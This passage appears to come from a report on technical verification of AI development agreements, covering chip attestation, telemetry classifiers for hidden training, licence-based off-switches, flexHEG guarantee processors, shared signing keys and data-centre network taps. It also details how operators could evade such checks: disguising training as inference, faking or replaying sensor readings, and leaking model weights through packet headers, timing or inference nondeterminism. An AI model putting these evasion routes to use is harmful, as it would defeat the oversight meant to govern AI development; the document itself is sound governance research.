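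The test fell short of the design. Google couldn't easily rewrite its model to use only open-source operations, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the protected machine's operating system to confirm its hash. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that checked the attestation, and many of the paper's authors work there. A tester who trusts Google not to cheat may accept this, but a Verifier who suspected Google would need a stricter arrangement. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing speed.

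### Training disguised as inference

A rule may allow a company to use models to answer customers' requests (inference) but forbid it to train new ones. One way to check is to look for the physical signs of training. Inference passes data through the model once, in the forward direction. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights.

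Ansari observed in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether such methods could catch an operator who disguised the work. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they sampled nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models and included training, inference, and other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

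Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier to recognise them. To imitate an operator with a new disguise, they left one family at a time out of the classifier's training and tested the classifier on that family. Accuracy averaged 92.2% but fell to about 43% on the hardest disguise.

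That disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged, and mixed these short updates with large amounts of inference. LoRA is better suited to modifying an existing model than to building a new one from scratch. The four disguises tested in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) also cut training speed by between 28% and 69%.

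False alarms would be a practical problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. If a regulator used it once on each of 10,000 chips that were only serving customers, it would flag about 300. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce that number but let more hidden training go undetected.

The method also assumes that the readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's own software reads the counters, so it could invent the numbers or replay a recording of permitted work. Either the chip would have to sign the readings before that software could alter them, or the Verifier would need its own instrument, such as an external current probe. Gargiulo and Kulp attached such a probe to a single GPU, as did Kimpson (2026) in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

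The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. In some reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training examples, so the chips spend part of a training run doing what looks like inference. A certificate based on the code could record both activities, but a regulator would still have to decide how to count them.

### Thousands of chips, and chips that do other work

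A leading model may train on 100,000 chips, but the tests described here used at most eight, all in one server. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. Trask and colleagues leave larger clusters for future work.

A cheating operator could mix compliant chips with others that keep no records. An unrecorded processor could then give instructions to a certified GPU, or unrecorded chips could exchange data among themselves. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip require a certificate from the others before working with them, and encrypt the connection so that no other device could join later. But encryption would also hide the traffic from a network tap. They suggest operators could leave confidential mode off in normal use and switch it on for occasional tests of a small part of the cluster.

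Shavit's snapshots have a scaling problem too. If 100,000 chips each save one every ten days, the cluster saves 10,000 a day. If saving each snapshot paused the whole training run for a second, the run would lose almost three hours a day. Each chip could save snapshots less often, because such a large run would leave evidence on many chips, but inspectors would then have to examine more chips.

AI chips also do scientific work, such as climate modelling, that a rule on AI may not cover. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell such a job from training. Until someone found one, he proposed exempting some chips from logging and pressing operators to reduce the number of exempt chips over time.

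Even a small exemption could leave too much computing unchecked. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s exempts 10% for science. At 40% of their peak speed, those 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order, in about 290 days. The Verifier would therefore need some evidence about the scientific jobs as well. Shavit suggests that the software that translates scientific programs into chip instructions could sign its output to help identify these jobs.

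### Whoever holds the keys

All these attestations depend on the key inside the chip and on the manufacturer's certification that the matching public key is genuine. With a stolen or falsely certified key, an ordinary computer could sign a valid-looking record of a job that never ran, or receive a developer's weights and copy them.

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company can't break the protection by itself but could with the manufacturer's help. That is reassuring to a bank that rents a server from Google, since Intel and Nvidia have little reason to help Google spy on the bank. It is much less reassuring if the suspected cheat is a government that can give orders to both the cloud company and the manufacturer.

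Weaknesses in the hardware could make collusion unnecessary. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but not those in the permanent circuits. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the result from one it trusts. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also makes the model easier to steal, because every machine needs a copy of the weights and an attacker has to break into only one of them.

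## Can a chip enforce a rule by itself?

A signed certificate can show that a developer trained a forbidden model, but the model already exists by the time the Verifier reads the certificate. Some researchers have therefore designed chips that would stop working before a violation occurs. In the simplest design, called offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it holds a valid permit signed by a regulator.

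### A permit that runs out

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper on such licences, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues looked for technical features that could exempt some chips from US export controls. As O'Gara and colleagues describe the scheme, a licence states how much work the chip may do, a meter measures that work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The throttle could also limit only one function, such as moving data to and from memory.

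The scheme is "offline" because the chip never has to contact the regulator. Its owner can email a list of chip numbers and carry the licences into the data centre on a memory stick. CNAS (2024) suggests that the issuer could stop renewing a licence if the owner bought the chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, but if a customer breaks the lock, Intel risks losing only sales.

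Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that could reach existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file with a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, all signed by the regulator. The chip handles it as follows:

1. It checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine.
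2. It permanently records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the same licence again.
3. It adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works.
4. When the meter reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an H100, would use it up in about 6.8 days.

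A licence could instead expire on a fixed date, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't turn back. Counting cycles is easier, but a licence measured in cycles doesn't run down while the chip is switched off. An owner who expected the regulator to stop issuing licences could save up unused ones and keep working for months afterwards. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, the regulator ask for a signed record of those each chip has used.

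The chip has to record used licences in memory that its owner can't rewrite. Petrie prefers microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, though perhaps only tens or hundreds are spare. If each licence used one fuse and 100 were left, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years. Monthly licences would need only 60 fuses over five years, but a chip could then keep running for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it.

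According to Nvidia's public documentation, the H100 checks its firmware's signature and prevents owners from going back to older versions. Petrie infers that the H100 has the basic features the scheme needs, but he didn't test the scheme on a chip. The firmware is also a single point of failure. If the manufacturer signed one release with a flaw in the licence check, owners who avoided later updates could exploit the flaw indefinitely.

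### Limits on linking chips

RAND's "fixed set" is meant to limit how many chips can work together. A hospital or a university can do a lot with a few hundred chips, but a developer training a leading model needs many thousands.

O'Gara and colleagues compare the fixed set, chosen at the factory, with an adjustable cap on connections. Under the cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip that tries to connect, and accepts connections only up to a maximum. Raising the maximum requires authorisation from a trusted party such as a regulator. If the regulator lowers the maximum, the chip drops the extra connections at its next check.

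Deciding which equipment should enforce the cap is harder. An ordinary processor in a server can detect only its own connections, and a network switch can detect only its immediate neighbours. Cluster-management software can track the whole cluster, but the operator controls it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting everything that leaves an AI chip and limiting how many other chips receive the key. An operator might still get around this by passing data through the ordinary processors in each server. That route would be slower, and chip designers could add a delay to slow it further.

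Better training methods could weaken these limits without anyone breaking the hardware. Suppose two fixed sets are training one model with 100 billion weights, and each full exchange between them involves 200 gigabytes, which takes 200 seconds over a link that carries one gigabyte a second. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sets exchange data after every step, the chips spend 95% of their time waiting. If a new method requires an exchange only once every 500 steps, they spend less than 4% of their time waiting. O'Gara and colleagues expect such progress to affect licences less, because every chip still needs its own permit however it communicates.

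### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

An attacker who defeats the licence check in a chip's firmware can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing this one check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block does a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data, and stops when its permission runs out.

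A regulator can't rely on sending a signal to turn a chip off, because the owner could disconnect or shield it. The blocks instead work like a dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver stops pressing it:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero. It generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to whoever issues the licences.
2. The issuer signs the nonce and returns it as a licence.
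3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
4. The block subtracts one for every operation it performs, and stops at zero.

An old licence won't work because it contains the wrong nonce. Even if issuers had signed 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matched one of them would be about 1 in 10²⁵. The issuer keeps the private key, so the block stores no secret that an attacker could extract and use to sign licences.

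Petrie repeats the circuit because physical attacks are unreliable. One kind, a "glitch" attack, briefly disturbs the voltage to make a circuit skip a check. If this works on any one block 99% of the time, an attacker who must get past 1,000 blocks with only one try at each has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of success, or about 1 in 23,000. An attacker who could retry without damaging the chip would do much better, so Petrie suggests adding detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense a glitch.

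Repeating the circuit doesn't help if every block has the same design flaw, or if an attacker routes data around the blocks. Petrie therefore recommends using several kinds of block, including one that works without any cryptography. This block and the issuer both store the same 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, someone who had copied them all would know at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year.

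The September 2025 paper gives a design and an analysis of possible attacks, but reports no circuit simulation or test chip. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate a chip's layout and that a fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work. The design would also need the support of a leading chip maker.

Sending out the nonces is another difficulty. Petrie expects about 10 kilobytes per chip, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about a gigabyte at each renewal. A developer that keeps its cluster disconnected to prevent theft would have to make sure nobody had hidden stolen data among these random-looking numbers.

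### FlexHEG and a training limit

Licences and off-switches control whether a chip works, but don't distinguish between a permitted job and a forbidden one. The security processor in a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is meant to tell them apart. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

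Dalrymple and three co-authors developed the idea in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024). The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency then commissioned a three-part study, published in April 2025. Its first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, uses a somewhat broader definition and makes blocking optional, so a chip's owner could use the same equipment just to prove claims about the work done on the chip.

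The added processor, called a guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else. Data and instructions have to pass through it, and it can inspect, encrypt, sign or block them. An interlock prevents the AI chip from carrying out instructions that the guarantee processor hasn't approved. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If its sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its keys and can destroy the AI chip.

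Petrie and colleagues prefer a separate guarantee processor because outsiders could inspect it more easily than a circuit inside a manufacturer's secret design, and because several brands of AI chip could use it. But someone could divert AI chips before assembly and use them without restrictions. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to pair each AI chip cryptographically with one guarantee processor.

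Suppose several states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The interim report's method would work roughly like this:

1. The states sign firmware that contains the limit. The guarantee processors accept only firmware with the required signatures.
2. A developer starts training a model from random weights, with a total of zero FLOP.
3. Each guarantee processor records how much computation its chip has done. When the chip sends results to another chip, the processor attaches this figure as a signed "receipt".
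4. The guarantee processor at the other end checks the receipts, traces them back to the random starting weights, and adds up the computation.
5. If the next operation would take the total over 10²⁶ FLOP, the interlock blocks it.

The receipts stay with the weights, so a developer can't avoid the limit by stopping a run and continuing it a month later.

The processors need a model's full training history as well as its latest total. Suppose two clusters each take a copy of a model that has already used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, train it with another 10²⁵, and then combine the results. The combined model has used 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the limit. If the processors added the two clusters' totals, they would count the shared history twice, get 1.2 × 10²⁶, and block a legal operation.

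With blocking switched off, the guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model with a certain hash took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Verifier wouldn't learn the exact figure or how the developer trained the model. If blocking were switched on, the developer might not have to report anything, because the chip itself would prevent violations.

The count is reliable only if the processors recognise weights when they receive them. As with workload certificates, a developer could hide a partly trained model in what it calls training data and claim to be starting from random weights. Petrie and colleagues think careful software engineering can make complex checks robust. If real-time checking proves too difficult, they would have inspectors analyse the receipts afterwards, but the chips would then not prevent the violation.

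A FLOP limit is also one of the easier rules to write as a program. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the April study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that harm often depends on what people do with a result. A chip can't detect from the computation how people will use the result.

In August 2024, a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues described it as a starting point for other researchers, said it would not meet all of their own security requirements, and gave no test results. The April 2025 study expressed confidence that some version would work, but predicted that early versions would compromise on security and the complexity of their rules.

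### Why prevent a violation instead of punishing it?

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), whose first author also co-wrote the FlexHEG reports, argues that penalties are useless if a violation causes a catastrophe. The first part of the April study adds that the threat of punishment doesn't deter terrorists who don't care about it or states powerful enough to resist it. Licences would also restrict chips that nobody can find, because a smuggled chip would eventually become useless if its licence couldn't be renewed.

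*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes offline licensing furthest, presenting it as a "pause button". By no longer issuing licences, a central authority could halt large-scale AI development even on chips already in use. But a government given this power for AI emergencies could also use it in a trade dispute. A hospital in Brazil whose chips needed weekly licences from Washington would depend on good relations between Brazil and the United States. Aarne and Petrie warn that whoever issues licences could restrict particular users arbitrarily. They suggest a less selective rule, under which a chip locks unless it is near an authorised landmark server. The owner of the servers could then restrict chips by location but could not single out individual devices.

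Outages could have the same effect without any political motive. In the embedded design, every block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. After a power cut at a data centre with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip, the issuer would have to sign 100 million licences before all the chips could work again. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. Longer licences would help during an internet outage, but not after a power cut, because the chips would have lost their allowances.

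The private signing key is the most valuable target. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and thousands of security blocks would accept them. In Petrie's 2024 design, the matching public key is in the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with an update. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, which protects it from tampering but makes it impossible to change after a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

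Losing the key would be just as serious. If someone destroyed every copy, no chip that depended on it could ever get another licence. Keeping backups in several countries reduces this risk but gives thieves more places to steal it from.

### Who should hold the keys?

The usual answer to these risks is to share control. Petrie thinks chip makers shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they might hesitate to refuse a customer, but they could deliver licences that others had approved. Several regulators could each hold a key, and a licence would be valid only if enough of them signed it.

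Suppose five governments each hold one key, and a licence needs *k* signatures. A thief then has to steal *k* keys, and any 6 − *k* governments can stop all renewals by refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Keys a thief must steal | Governments that can stop all chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures gives better protection against theft and against a government that wants to license its own violations. But it also lets a smaller group of governments shut everyone down by withholding their signatures. Shared control lets the parties choose how to balance these risks, but it can't remove both.

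Choosing how many signatures to require is harder with only two rivals. If the US and China both had to sign, either could switch off the other's chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, each could license its own chips, and the system would restrain neither. If a third party also held a key and any two signatures were enough, two of the three could overrule the other, and both rivals would worry about which side the third party would take.

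Aarne and Petrie avoid some of this by setting different thresholds for different decisions. A small group of major states or blocs would all have to sign new firmware to change the rules. Any one of them could keep a particular user's chips running by signing a licence, so switching that user off would require all of them to refuse. This protects users from one hostile government, but it would be useless to the US for enforcing its own export controls if China could sign licences for Chinese buyers.

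The firmware would expire after perhaps three months, so everyone would have to install the latest rules. If the states couldn't agree on the next version, every chip would lock, so a single state could demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the current version.

If extensions needed only one signature, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority to sign makes this harder. The other states could also request a signed statement of the firmware version from every chip, though the government might claim that any chips without one had been lost in transit.

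Another safeguard is a permanent set of basic rights for chip owners. Even after the firmware expired, small clusters could run anything, and larger ones could still use certain models the states had already approved. A country that lost a vote could therefore keep its essential services running. Aarne and Petrie call this safeguard "technically very challenging" for early versions. They also expect smaller countries to be reluctant to join a system run by the major powers, and suggest that these countries could share a key as a bloc.

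Shared keys offer little protection against a state that has secretly learned to bypass the hardware. Such a state could ignore the rules on its own chips and use its veto to keep them in force on everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make automatic enforcement unacceptable to major states.

They also compare automatic enforcement with an agreement in which chips only report what they do. In their simple model of a race between two blocs, each side values winning at up to 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and the first to cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning. If an unrestrained race carries even a 10% risk of catastrophe, both sides may prefer to keep the agreement. The agreement is more stable when a side that cheats can gain less before the other responds.

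Aarne and Petrie expect reporting alone to be more stable than automatic enforcement in most cases, even though they helped design a system that can enforce rules. With reporting alone, a government that caught its rival cheating could abandon the limits immediately, whereas under automatic enforcement it would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips. Enforcement would be the better choice if a cheater could gain a decisive advantage within hours, which they did not consider particularly plausible in April 2025.

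## Can a data centre be checked with equipment outside its chips?

Location checks, attestation and off-switches all rely on something inside the AI chip, such as a key, firmware or a special circuit. Many chips already in use lack these features, and new chips take years to design and manufacture. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a data centre without changing its chips, by monitoring what enters and leaves the building, what the machines hold in memory and how much power they draw.

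*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that if governments needed verification soon, external sensors might be one of the most effective ways to check that certain chips weren't part of a large training run. The technology exists, and inspectors would need only limited access.

Cankaya, who designed a complete system for MIRI that monitors data centres from outside their chips, wants operators to be able to install such equipment within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. He thinks governments and companies will accept it only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, that means less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million.

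He also wants to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and by his account they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

### Following one request through Cankaya's system

A network tap copies or fingerprints the traffic passing through a cable. Financial firms already use taps to keep records for regulators. The German stock exchange, for example, used 60 taps in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

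Cankaya's design divides a data centre's AI servers into groups of perhaps a few hundred chips and puts a tap on every data link out of each group.

1. **Capture:** The request enters the servers through a tapped cable, and the translation leaves the same way. The tap copies everything on the cable, including other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' logins, without sorting any of it.
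2. **Commitment:** The tap hashes the data in small batches and sends only the hashes to the Prover and the Verifier. Each records when they arrive. The tap adds no timestamps of its own, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.
3. **Storage:** The Prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else. It keeps the letter and the translation, and lists which hashes belong to which request.
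4. **Challenge:** Weeks later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers the translation. The Prover sends the original data and the technical details of the job to an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
5. **Re-execution:** These computers check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the letter again, and compare the new translation with the recorded one.
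6. **Screening:** Other software checks the job against the rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list and whether the request had a forbidden purpose.
7. **Disclosure:** If everything is in order, the only information that comes out is the list of hashes the Verifier asked about. If not, the computers release the hashes of the suspicious data.

The isolated facility contains three separate sets of computers. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three sets receive the same data and must agree before any result leaves the facility.

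Harack and colleagues would send the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre, whereas Cankaya keeps them in the Prover's building. This avoids exposing the Prover's secrets in transit, but every monitored data centre needs its own closely guarded room. The Verifier's computers in that room handle model weights and customers' data, so even a very small leak could matter. The room might hold only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

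Re-running a large model also requires fast AI chips, which the parties don't trust. In Cankaya's solution, a small trusted computer gives the chip the letter but not the recorded translation, then compares the chip's translation with the recorded one. A compromised chip can't simply return the recorded translation, because the chip never receives it.

A challenge can fail in three ways. If the Prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails outright. If re-execution gives a different answer, the Prover may have misdescribed the job, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three sets of computers disagree, they release nothing and an investigation begins.

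Because the Prover keeps the records, the Verifier can also examine old jobs with new software, so someone who cheats today has to avoid detection by programs written later. Cankaya prefers records of individual jobs to totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, because you can't tell from a total that someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

The system is better suited to inference than to training. A customer's answer has to leave the building, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other over much faster internal networks. To monitor training, the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample those internal links, and Amodo is still studying whether it can reliably split the light in such fast cables. A tap on the outside connection can make a hidden job's result hard to get out, but it can't stop the job from running.

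### The Secure Gateway Device

A Prover might try to smuggle out a forbidden model by hiding it in ordinary-looking traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote in April 2026, describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that removes most of the places where data could be hidden before the traffic leaves.

Traffic from the internet normally arrives encrypted, and equipment at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. The device sits just behind this equipment, where it can read the traffic before the internal network distributes it to the servers. Outgoing traffic passes through the device in the opposite direction.

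Data travel in packets, and each packet has a header with delivery information, some of which is arbitrary. For example, the computer that opens a connection chooses a port number, and it can send one secret bit by choosing 5000 instead of 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The time between packets can also carry a message.

One part of the device, the active warden, overwrites these arbitrary fields with random values and keeps a table of its changes so that replies still reach the right place. It also holds packets for perhaps 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. Another processor hashes the packets' contents but not their headers, so the warden's changes don't affect the hash.

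The random values can't come from one side alone, because that side could use them to hide messages. A fixed rule would be unsafe as well, since an attacker who could predict the values might hijack connections. The two sides instead generate them together:

1. The Prover's device picks a random string of bits, such as 1011, and the Verifier's device picks another, such as 0110.
2. Each device sends the other a commitment to its string.
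3. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their strings and check them against the commitments.
4. They combine the strings by writing 1 wherever the bits differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101.

The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly, and neither can change its choice after learning the other's. Real strings would be much longer, and the devices would prepare them in bulk to avoid delaying the traffic.

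The hashes present a similar problem. The Verifier wouldn't trust hashes from the Prover's processor. The Verifier's own processor would read all the Prover's traffic, and the Prover doesn't want it to send anything out in secret. The solution is an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering through one leaves through both. It has no electronics or software, and either side can inspect it under a microscope.

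The Verifier's processor calculates the hashes, and a splitter gives the Prover an identical copy of all its output. The Prover compares the copy with its own calculation. The Prover's equipment then converts the signal to electricity and back to light and sends it on with new timing, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light itself. A second splitter lets the Verifier confirm that the hashes came through unchanged. Each side therefore needs to trust only the glass and its own processor, although a supply-chain attack could still compromise that processor.

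### Storage, bandwidth and cost

The feasibility estimates assume a very demanding case, in which 100,000 Hopper-generation GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second for customers all year. Each token leaves in a separate message of about 200 bytes, most of which is formatting. The cluster would therefore send out 40 gigabytes a second.

| Task | Amount | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing the traffic | 320 gigabits a second | One FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second with 13% of its circuits |
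| The Prover's records for a year | 1,260 petabytes | 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes each, for €22.5 million |
| The Verifier's hashes for a year, at one per token | 200 petabytes | About 7,100 of the same disks, for €3.6 million |

Hashing each token separately would also be insecure. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so the Verifier could hash every possible message and find the one that matches. The paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together, which would also reduce the number of hashes. If the Prover stored only the tokens, at four bytes each, and recreated the formatting when needed, a year's records would shrink to about 25 petabytes.

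The disks alone would cost €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the price of 100,000 H100s. The system also needs taps, computers for re-execution, guards, and protection against radio signals and other side channels. Neither paper gives a total price, so it is unclear whether the whole system would meet Cankaya's 1% target.

The estimate also covers only answers to customers. Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic in AI data centres as an open question. If other traffic made the total ten times larger and the Prover had to store it all just as wastefully, the disks alone would cost €225 million, or roughly 7–9% of the price of the chips. The 10% target therefore looks achievable for the electronics, but reaching 1% would depend on efficient storage and the amount of other traffic.

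The Secure Gateway Device is a design that its inventors have tested only in a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, and the cluster in their example would need about 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built active wardens that work at 100 gigabits a second, and armies and stock exchanges use similar components, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. The inventors expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they also want security specialists to try to break it.

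Even a working device would leave some ways to send secrets. An operator could fake hardware failures and encode data in the exact moment each answer breaks off. At a normal failure rate for 200,000 GPUs, this would leak about a kilobit a day, far too little to export a model. The answers themselves could carry much more data if the Verifier couldn't reproduce them exactly.

### Getting the same answer twice

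Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of a sum can change its total. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many circuits, and how it splits them can depend on the batch size, the number of requests it is handling at once. When the Verifier re-runs a request, the result may therefore differ slightly from the original, and occasionally the model will choose a different word.

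The Verifier could accept near matches, but then the Prover could hide data in the permitted differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* uses earlier work by Rinberg and colleagues to estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 busy GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the leak would be 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case that assumes the Prover controls every answer.

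Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reports that most of the apparent randomness has identifiable causes. He ran two widely used inference programs, unmodified, on rented Nvidia GPUs, typically with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when he kept the GPU model, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size the same. Two different cards of the same model also gave identical results, and the content of the other requests in a batch made no difference.

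The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to whole numbers. These models use a software routine that adds results in the order they arrive, which varies from run to run. When Cankaya used a different routine on one such model, its results became repeatable.

Of the conditions that have to match, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during normal service, so the Prover would have to log one extra whole number for each batch the model processes. The rounding would then serve as a fingerprint of the hardware and software, because a false statement about either would usually change it.

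The Verifier may not need the same GPU. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs, the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. He mostly tested it on separate parts of Qwen 3 4B, a small model with about four billion weights, but also reports a successful check of one complete pass through the model. He hasn't optimised the program for speed, and leading models are many times larger.

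Developers could instead change how they run their models. Cankaya cites software from Thinking Machines Lab that makes results independent of batch size but reduces output by about 20%. Cankaya also cites DeepSeek's claim that its own version reduces output very little. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) goes further by using whole numbers, for which the order of addition doesn't matter. It reports identical results on different hardware, but a developer would have to use this arithmetic when serving customers too.

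Training is harder to replay because small errors accumulate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that when a second device recomputed training updates, the differences were small but grew with the length of the recomputed stretch. Recomputing shorter stretches is more accurate but adds overhead to training. In the paper's inference tests, 32-bit numbers reduced the error by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but they take up twice as much memory as the 16-bit numbers common in AI.

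### How many records does the Verifier need to check?

Re-running every job would take about as much computing as the original work, so Cankaya's system checks a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is illicit. One random check misses the illicit records with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

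detection probability = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of records are illicit, a Verifier who checks 3,000 random records has about a 95% chance of finding at least one illicit record, since the chance of missing them all is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are illicit | Chance of detection if 0.1% are illicit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
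| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a data centre ten times larger needs no more checks for the same result. But the same percentage of cheating amounts to more cheating in a larger data centre. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million requests.

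Random checks are therefore good at detecting large violations and poor at detecting rare ones. If a government used an approved model for 1,000 forbidden requests a day in that fleet, 3,000 random checks would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of finding one. This matters because Cankaya wants the system to enforce lists of forbidden uses, some of which might be dangerous even in small numbers.

The formula also assumes that the Prover can't predict which records the Verifier will choose. The hash commitments stop the Prover from changing a record after it learns the choice. The formula further assumes that checking an illicit record always exposes it. If the screening software recognised only half of illicit records, 3,000 checks would have a 78% chance of finding one when 0.1% of records were illicit, and the Verifier would need 6,000 checks to get back to 95%.

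Finally, the illicit work has to be among the records. If someone gets a result out through a hidden radio or runs the job at an undeclared site, the Verifier could check every hash and find nothing.

Slow methods become more practical because a small sample can be enough. Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the isolated facility, since the Verifier's computers would not need to handle the Prover's data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A hundred GPUs, or 0.05% of the fleet in his example, could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, the Verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were illicit. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback because they use whole-number arithmetic and don't yet reproduce a GPU's exact rounding.

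### Deterring a covert adversary

Cankaya considers a 95% chance of detection useful for a treaty because he assumes a "covert adversary", a term he takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary will cheat if it expects to get away with it, but badly wants to avoid being caught. The same 95% would be a poor standard for a lock on a nuclear weapon, since the remaining 5% could be disastrous.

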